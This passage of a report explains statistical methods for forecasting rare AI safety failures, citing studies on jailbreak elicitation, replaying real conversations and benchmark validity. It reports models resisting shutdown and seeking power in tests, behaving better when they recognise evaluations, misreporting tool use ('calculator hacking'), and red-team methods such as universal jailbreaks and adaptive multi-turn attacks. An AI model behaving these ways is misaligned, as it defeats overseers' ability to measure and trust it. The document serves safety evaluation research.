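5. The evaluator extends the line to rarer queries, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches, the line is

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d · ln n,

where the fit determines c and d. Suppose the top 1% of queries reach p = 0.0001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.001. These two points are enough to draw a line by hand.

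| Share of queries | −ln p | Score | p | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.91 | −1.07 | 0.05 | forecast |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.23 | −0.21 | 0.29 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.29 to the score, which multiplies −ln p by 0.75. The double logarithm keeps the forecasts below 1. If p kept rising tenfold with each step, it would reach 1 at a million queries and 10 at ten million, which is impossible for a probability.

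The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this kind of plot, so Jones and colleagues call their method the Gumbel-tail method. Their reason for expecting this pattern in language models is only a loose analogy with how training improves a model, so the main evidence for the method is its test results.

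### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is Q(n), which is 2% for 100,000 queries in the example.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the line crosses 10% at about one query in 6.6 million.
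- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single response. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk matters most if an attacker can find the riskiest query and repeat it. Aggregate risk matters more when many people each ask once, and it can be high even if no single query is very risky. In the example, 100,000 queries would include about 1,000 from the top 1%. According to the line, their elicitation probabilities average about 0.00054, so these queries alone should produce 0.54 failures on average, which means a 42% chance of at least one. Yet the forecast for the riskiest query is only one failure in 50 attempts.

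### Tests on dangerous chemistry and biology

Jones and colleagues took 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries per question to draw out the answer. They forecast from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024, so the results do not cover the models people use now.

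Most of the measurements save computing by using the probability of one fixed sentence containing the answer, or of a keyword in that sentence once the model has written the words before it. The sentence figures understate the chance of a harmful response, because a model can give the same information in many other words. The keyword figures can overstate it, because they are calculated as if the model had already begun to answer.

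They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses it to estimate the maximum in a larger sample. The baseline depends mostly on typical queries, while the line depends only on the ten riskiest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. It also includes a separate test of misaligned choices.

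| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

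The line did best on behaviour frequency, with a typical error of a factor of about six, compared with more than 4,000 for the baseline. Averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random test sets reduced the error to a factor of 2.4, but a developer with one small test set can't do this, because drawing that many sets uses most or all of the 100,000 queries.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real failures. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time. A developer would also need to know how often it gives false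 alarms.

The forecasts also helped somewhat in choosing between two models to write attack queries, a cheap one and a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the right one. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

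People can also set off failures without meaning to. Companies adapt a model with a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions, and some system prompts might make the model more likely to seek power. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. They then put 107 questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two possible answers. Of these, 41 were about gaining power, and the rest were about avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist a temporary shutdown for updates. They defined the elicitation probability as the probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer.

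The published errors combine all three kinds of question. The error for worst-query risk is very small partly because the test includes easy cases, in which some system prompt already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In cases where no system prompt did so, the line's error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, modestly better than the baseline's 0.28. For behaviour frequency, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 11, while the baseline was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

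### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, attribute part of the error in worst-query forecasts to sampling noise. The test queries are drawn at random, so the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model.

The noise also tends to push forecasts upwards. The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a frequency of about one in 1,000, based on its rank, but the true frequency of such a score, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. This makes the line too steep. With 44 test queries, 891 deployment queries and a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast equals the top score expected from 2.7 times as many deployment queries. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias but not the noise.

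This bias probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. A perfectly accurate line would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the level that one query in n reaches is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

Curvature is another source of error. The forecast is too low if the scores of rarer queries rise faster than the line, and too high if they rise more slowly. Ten points can appear to lie on a straight line even if the tail bends further out.

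The most dangerous error comes from kinds of input missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test misses the trick, the evaluator fits the line to the other queries and forecasts a worst-query risk of 2%, when the true figure is 50%. The trick alone should cause about five failures in deployment.

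Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real messages. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all eleven.

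In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, they forecast from 250 prompts to another 2,050. The highest probability among the 2,050 was 3.2%, about 60 times the forecast, even though the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates. An offensive first word is a mild failure, and the result may not carry over to severe ones. Still, it is a reason for caution about the earlier tests, because one model wrote all their queries for each question from the same instructions. Those queries were probably more alike than real users' messages and less likely to include a rare kind that the test set had missed.

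### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common queries can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make its scores easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

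Schwarzer and Niekum tried this in two artificial settings, which they built so that the original forecast would usually be too low. In a password game, a small language model has instructions never to reveal a password, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. In a gridworld, a simulated agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on traps. Only 0.32% of the password prompts, for example, contained text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none.

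Training reduced the squared error on new cases about 60-fold in the password game and 14-fold in the gridworld, so the error itself fell by factors of about eight and four. In the password game, ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecasts each reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In the gridworld, training the agent to perform better worked about as well, reducing the squared error 15-fold.

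A model's failures can also become easier to forecast because the model has become less safe. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method avoids this by applying only adjustments that would lower a query's risk score. It made the highest probability of a leak about 40 orders of magnitude lower, so low that the forecast's accuracy hardly matters.

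Much of the improvement came from squeezing the highest scores closer together, which reduces the error without making the tail straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the forecasts got worse on a measure that removes this effect. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also tested a gentler method that limits both the squeezing and the change to the model. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and almost none of the WildChat improvement came from squeezing.

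The gentler method is more relevant to a developer who wants a better forecast for a model that is otherwise ready for release. But Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the new prompts they tested were all of the kinds used in training. The training also needs scores for deployment-sized sets of queries, so it is worthwhile mainly if the developer will later make many forecasts from small tests.

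### Forecasts without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues made a more cautious forecast. They used importance sampling to estimate each query's probability of producing any response that the judge considered harmful, which avoids relying on one fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

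1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of test queries exceed the threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, using a random 30% as the test set to predict the results for the other 70%, the deployment set. The predictions were close at several thresholds. However, the task was easy because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set. With 25 paraphrases of each request, almost every request would have appeared in both sets.

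The formula can't forecast a level of risk that the test never reached. If no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the calculated risk is zero for any number of new queries. An evaluator who wants to forecast higher levels needs a fitted line, but could fit that line to Angell and colleagues' estimates.

### When to rely on the line

Extrapolation is reasonable if the test queries resemble those in real use, include every important kind, and have top scores that lie close to a line. Even if the fit is good, changes in users or conditions can make the forecast unreliable. How far the forecast extrapolates also matters. The longest forecasts of worst-query risk that Jones and colleagues tested went from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because this makes the line only a little longer on a logarithmic plot.

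A small error in the slope can change the forecast greatly over that distance. In the example, if the top 0.1% of queries (a single query in a test of 1,000) reach 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the riskiest query in a billion falls from 29% to 9%. The frequency of queries above 10% falls from one in 6.6 million to one in 1.7 billion.

A developer can check the method on its own data. With 10,000 scored queries, it can forecast from a random 100 to the other 9,900, compare the forecast with the actual result, and repeat this for many random splits. The spread of errors gives a rough margin for forecasts that extrapolate about as far. The developer can also refit the line to the highest 20 or 50 scores. If the tail is straight, the forecast should change little. A consistent shift suggests that the tail bends or that the test mixes different kinds of query.

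If the developer estimates the elicitation probabilities by sampling, it should measure the riskiest queries again with fresh samples, because some of them will have reached the top ten by luck. The riskiest of n queries can also exceed Q(n). To find a level that the riskiest query has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the developer has to read the line at about 20n. In the example, this raises the figure for 100,000 queries from 2% to 7%, before any allowance for errors in the line.

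None of these checks can detect a kind of query that is absent from all the data. By the rule of three, a random test needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up one query in 10,000. For kinds the developer already knows about, it takes fewer queries to test each kind separately and fit a separate line to its results. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 of a billion queries will appear 100,000 times, so a test of 1,000 queries of that kind requires extrapolating by a factor of 100, instead of the factor of a million between 1,000 random queries and a billion.

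## Why test results may not hold in use

An evaluator can calculate a failure rate correctly and still be badly wrong about what will happen in real use, for reasons that more trials of the same kind won't fix. The test may have a different mix of inputs from real use, where some users may also search for failures on purpose. The model may distinguish test inputs from real ones and behave better on the test, or the benchmark may measure something other than safety.

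### Correcting the mix of inputs

Safety benchmarks contain far more dangerous requests than ordinary traffic does. An evaluator who knows how common each category of input is in real use can correct for this by reweighting. If w_k is the share of category k in the usage distribution and f_k is its failure rate in the test, the estimated failure rate in use is

p = Σ w_k · f_k.

Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts in three categories.

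| Category | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real use | Failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 5,000 | 200 | 4% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Plain harmful requests | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 1% | 5 |
| Ordinary requests | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 98.9% | 0 |

The failure rate in the test is 2.2%. After reweighting, it is 9 in 100,000, about 240 times lower.

The lower figure is also much less certain. By the rule of three, 1,000 ordinary requests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Because ordinary requests make up almost all traffic, they could add nearly 300 failures per 100,000 uses to the estimated nine. The evaluator would need about 33,000 ordinary requests without a failure to reduce that possible addition to nine.

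*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends a correction of this kind. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests are nearly three times as common in WildChat as requests about self-harm, so the estimated rate of unrefused requests is about six times as high for them, at 7 per 100,000 queries compared with 1.

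Reweighting corrects the balance between categories but not the differences within them. A benchmark's prompts about self-harm may be blunter than what distressed people write, and the model may handle the two differently. Reweighting also can't account for a category that is missing from the test, however common it is in use.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid much of this by taking its test inputs from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this method. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking judges these replies and, after release, the new model's real conversations, so the researchers can check their pre-release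 forecast.

A study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models tracked 20 kinds of failure. It compared replaying conversations with using OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In 13 comparable cases, a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7, which is about what guessing would achieve.

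OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from human red-teaming. This is useful evidence about known weak points, but prompts chosen for difficulty can't by themselves show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Forecasting the rates was harder than forecasting whether they would rise or fall. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations worked about as well as assuming that no rate would change from the previous model. Replaying gave the closer forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and its average score was no better. It did better when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer forecast in 8 of 11 cases.

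The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the result with its real failure rates. They concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. If the test software had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

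A perfect copy is much harder to build for agents, whose actions depend on files and online services that may have changed since the original run. For coding agents, the researchers had a language model simulate the tool results, giving it access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked the code and records. This shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the runs apart, but it doesn't show that an agent would fail equally often in both.

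Replaying traffic doesn't reliably catch rare failures either, since even a sample of a million conversations will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The study left out business customers, developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and conversations with attached files. People may also ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one for.

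Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested forecasts based on WildChat, a set of public chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for three recent GPT-5 models were wrong by an average factor of less than three. But for six kinds of failure closely connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so they are a poor substitute for long tasks.

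### Measuring effort instead of frequency

An attacker tries a prompt, studies the reply and adjusts the next attempt, rather than choosing inputs at random. Suppose only one message in ten billion in ordinary traffic would get a nerve-agent recipe out of a chatbot. If an expert can write such a message in an afternoon, that low rate offers little protection, and anyone the expert shares it with can use it immediately. For attacks, a more useful measure is how much time, skill or money is needed to cause a failure.

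The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that they found one in every system they tested, but that the effort needed for requests about biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. Progress varied widely between developers and between types of request.

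Such a comparison can rest on very few measurements. If each model's figure came from a single search, and the time to success varied as randomly as the wait for a rare event, an observed 40-fold difference would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true difference anywhere from almost none to about 1,600-fold. Having several independent teams test each model would narrow this range considerably, but their time is expensive.

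More recent results also differ widely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that in 2026 the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version. The research organisation FAR.AI measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of reliably breaking four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

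An estimate of the effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards applies to particular attackers and tools, and it can fall after release as people share techniques or automate the search for them. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to bypass will stop a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. The estimate also doesn't measure the harm from a successful attack, since a model may comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or useless to a novice.

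### Bounds for whole conversations

Evaluators can also combine the two approaches by defining a distribution of attacks and measuring how often they succeed. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, do this for conversations with a method called C3LLM. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime and had language models write related but less harmful questions for each goal. They kept 100 questions per goal and linked those with similar meanings.

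A program then builds conversations from these questions. One version picks them at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, while others follow the links between questions. An adaptive version favours questions closer to the harmful goal after the model answers, and questions further from it after the model refuses. For each goal and version, the researchers sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation would produce a catastrophic answer.

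The table gives the median interval across goals for the adaptive version.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as Nova Premier on chemistry and biology but much worse on cybercrime, which a single combined rate would have hidden. The intervals are wide because each is based on only 50 conversations. Even if none of the 50 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1%, so the method as Wang and colleagues used it can show that a model is dangerous but can't show that it is very safe. With 68 goals and four ways of building conversations, each model also has 272 intervals, and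 up to about 14 of them can be expected to miss the true value.

Testing whole conversations revealed much more risk than testing single questions. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the single-question failure rate in 157 of 160 cases. It exceeded the rate for a fixed set of five-question conversations by that much in only 22 of the 160. Most of the added risk therefore came from having a conversation, and less from sampling a wider variety of them.

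The researchers' certified bounds cover only an attacker who picks conversations the way their program does. Someone who finds the most effective conversation and repeats it may succeed far more often. The choice of distribution of conversations therefore matters as much as the statistics, and test designers have to justify it from what they know about real attackers.

### When a model recognises the test

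A model that behaves more carefully during tests has two failure rates. Let g be its failure rate when it believes it is in a test and h its failure rate when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the test inputs, the test will measure

a · g + (1 − a) · h.

Suppose a model never fails when it classifies an input as a test, and fails on one in 1,000 other inputs. If it correctly classifies 99% of test inputs, its measured failure rate will be one in 100,000. If it also misclassifies 5% of real inputs as tests, its failure rate in use will be 95 in 100,000. Ten million more trials would make the measured rate very precise, but the rate in use would still be 95 times as high. If the model correctly classified every test input, the evaluator would never see a failure.

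Models recognise many tests, and training can make them better at recognising them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment test in 14% of samples.

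Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or as real use. The other two measures used automatic monitors to search the model's written reasoning, one for suggestions that it was in an alignment test and the other for reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
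|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (hidden pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The first column shows only that GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked. The other two are more relevant because they concern what the model was thinking about while it worked. Their figures may still be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

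Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model appeared to be considering this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic describes the rates for the later Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and reports that mentions of being tested are significantly more frequent in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

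Showing that awareness changes behaviour is harder. Across all of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 deceived less often in runs where it mentioned being tested, but Apollo no longer treats this as clear evidence. Suppose a model recognises one obvious test in 80% of runs and deceives in 2%, while it recognises a subtler test in 10% of runs and deceives in 20%. Suppose also that, within each test, it deceives equally often whether or not it recognises the test. If both tests have the same number of runs, the combined deception rate is still 4% in runs with awareness and 17% in runs without it. Apollo found no consistent link between awareness and deception within individual tests, and concluded only that GPT-5 might behave better in tests than elsewhere.

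An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives stronger evidence. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, according to its account quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic acknowledged another possible explanation. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suppression would weaken a defence that also works in real use. The suppression also did little to reduce the model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

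Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions from tests that a model recognises. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo reported that preliminary tests of one Anthropic model found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

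Replayed conversations are the most convincing remedy so far, because GPT-5.2 reacted to them almost as it did to real ones. But real traffic contains very few situations where a model could, for example, sabotage its own oversight, so evaluators have to invent them, and a model is most likely to recognise invented scenarios as tests.

### When the benchmark measures something else

Even when a model takes realistic test inputs for real use, its score may be a poor measure of harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on a binary result, such as the share of responses that were harmful. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The review also found that 81% tested only for known risks, and 68% used isolated single exchanges. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat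 these counts as indicative.

Binary scoring becomes misleading when a single rate covers failures of very different severity. Yu and colleagues show how much severity can matter with a rough estimate of what copyright failures might cost a company that runs GPT-4 Turbo:

- The model fails on 0.6% of the relevant requests in a benchmark.
- Such requests make up about 1% of 3.6 million queries a year.
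- About 0.2% of failures lead to a legal claim.
- An average claim costs about $31,600.

Multiplying these figures gives about 0.43 claims a year and a loss of about $14,000. With the high-severity figure of $2.9 million per claim, the same benchmark score implies a loss of about $1.25 million a year. Most of these inputs are guesses to the nearest power of ten, so the results are only illustrative and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

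McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it for a decision. They also listed 196 ways to reduce these failures. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, covers five properties: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

BenchRisk assigns each failure mode a starting likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and a benchmark earns points by reducing either. For example, a developer with unlimited access to a benchmark can tune a model to pass it, a failure mode with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), which earns the benchmark 0.56 points.

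All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of the five properties. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk*, their average scores run from 0.115 to 0.706, where 1 is the most reliable. The severities and reductions are expert judgements, and when five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 items. BenchRisk also relies on a benchmark's public documentation and doesn't test whether the benchmark's results predict failures in use.

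### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety benchmark may also measure a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that some safety scores rose with capability. A developer could then present a gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

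In 2026, Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations that test for deception, self-preservation and other severe problems. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way, even though one test used everyday chats and the other used extreme scenarios.

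Everyday misbehaviour might predict severe misbehaviour, which would make cheap tests very valuable. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. If so, both tests would be measuring a "general safety-quality factor", and their agreement would provide little evidence about rare, severe failures. The judge, an OpenAI model, might also favour OpenAI's models. Rerunning the test with a different judge changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

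One remedy is to publish each safety score's correlation with general capability and to test whether the score still predicts failures in use among similarly capable models. Removing everything that correlates with capability would go too far, because a model that understands medicine better may give less dangerous advice, and patients benefit whatever the cause.

For other risks, a more capable model is more dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how developers used to treat low scores on dangerous skills as evidence of safety, because a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help build a bioweapon. Once a model passes such quizzes, its developer needs evidence that its safeguards work.

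### What imperfect benchmarks are still good for

A benchmark can reveal a real weakness even if it doesn't match real use, and the developer can work on that weakness without knowing how often it would cause failures in use. The distortions discussed here mostly affect what evaluators can conclude from a good result.

McGregor and colleagues also point out that many benchmarks were never meant to support decisions about deployment. Researchers who want to improve a model need public test questions to compare methods and see where the model fails. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but slows this research. A field could reasonably use open benchmarks for research and private ones for release decisions.

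An inaccurate benchmark can also be useful for comparing models. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by their failure rates on WildChat and in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement, even though the WildChat conversations were old and 3% of them consisted only of a greeting. If a benchmark exaggerates two models' failure rates by the same factor, the ratio of the two rates is still correct. This no longer holds if one model is better at recognising tests, because that improves its score without changing its behaviour in real use.

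## Tracking safety from one version to the next

Even an inaccurate benchmark can show which of two versions is safer, but only if it is large enough to separate a real change from chance. Suppose an old version fails once in 1,000 responses and the new version fails half as often. If an evaluator collects 1,000 responses from each, the new version will have fewer failures in only 47% of tests. The two will tie in 35%, and the new version will look worse in the other 18%.

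### How many responses a comparison needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of the two versions. An evaluator might want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal. This takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

responses from each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

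| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Responses needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | about 353,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | about 471,000 |

To detect that a small failure rate has halved, whatever the rate, an evaluator needs enough responses to produce about 47 failures from the old version and 24 from the new one. Harder prompts produce these failures in fewer responses. If the old version fails on 10% of a benchmark's prompts and the new one on 5%, about 430 prompts are enough. But the evaluator then has to assume that an improvement on hard prompts carries over to ordinary use.

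### Giving both versions the same prompts

A comparison of two versions is more sensitive if both answer the same prompts and the evaluator looks at the prompts where their results differ. Here is an invented example with 10,000 prompts.

| | New version fails | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Old version passes | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

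The totals alone, 100 failures for the old version and 80 for the new, don't support much of a conclusion, because two equally safe versions would differ by at least this much about 13% of the time. The 60 prompts that both versions fail don't help determine which is safer. Of the 60 prompts that only one version fails, the old version fails 40 and the new version fails 20. If the versions were equally safe, each of these failures would be equally likely to come from either version, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 1.3% of the time. This is McNemar's test, and its usual approximation is z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20), or about 2.6.

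Pairing helps when both versions tend to fail on the same prompts. It adds almost nothing when failures are rare and due to chance in sampling, because there will then be hardly any prompts on which both versions fail. Even so, the 20 prompts that only the new version fails are worth reading individually, because they may reveal a safety regression that the improved total hides.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

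Developers often report finding no significant rise in failures. Suppose the old version fails 10 times in 10,000 responses and the new one 15 times. The rise is not statistically significant, but its 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.13 percentage points, so the new version could be failing more than twice as often as the old one.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document published with the model) reports that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests that combine images and text. OpenAI describes a regression on hateful content as "not statistically significant", but that does not establish how large a regression the test could have missed.

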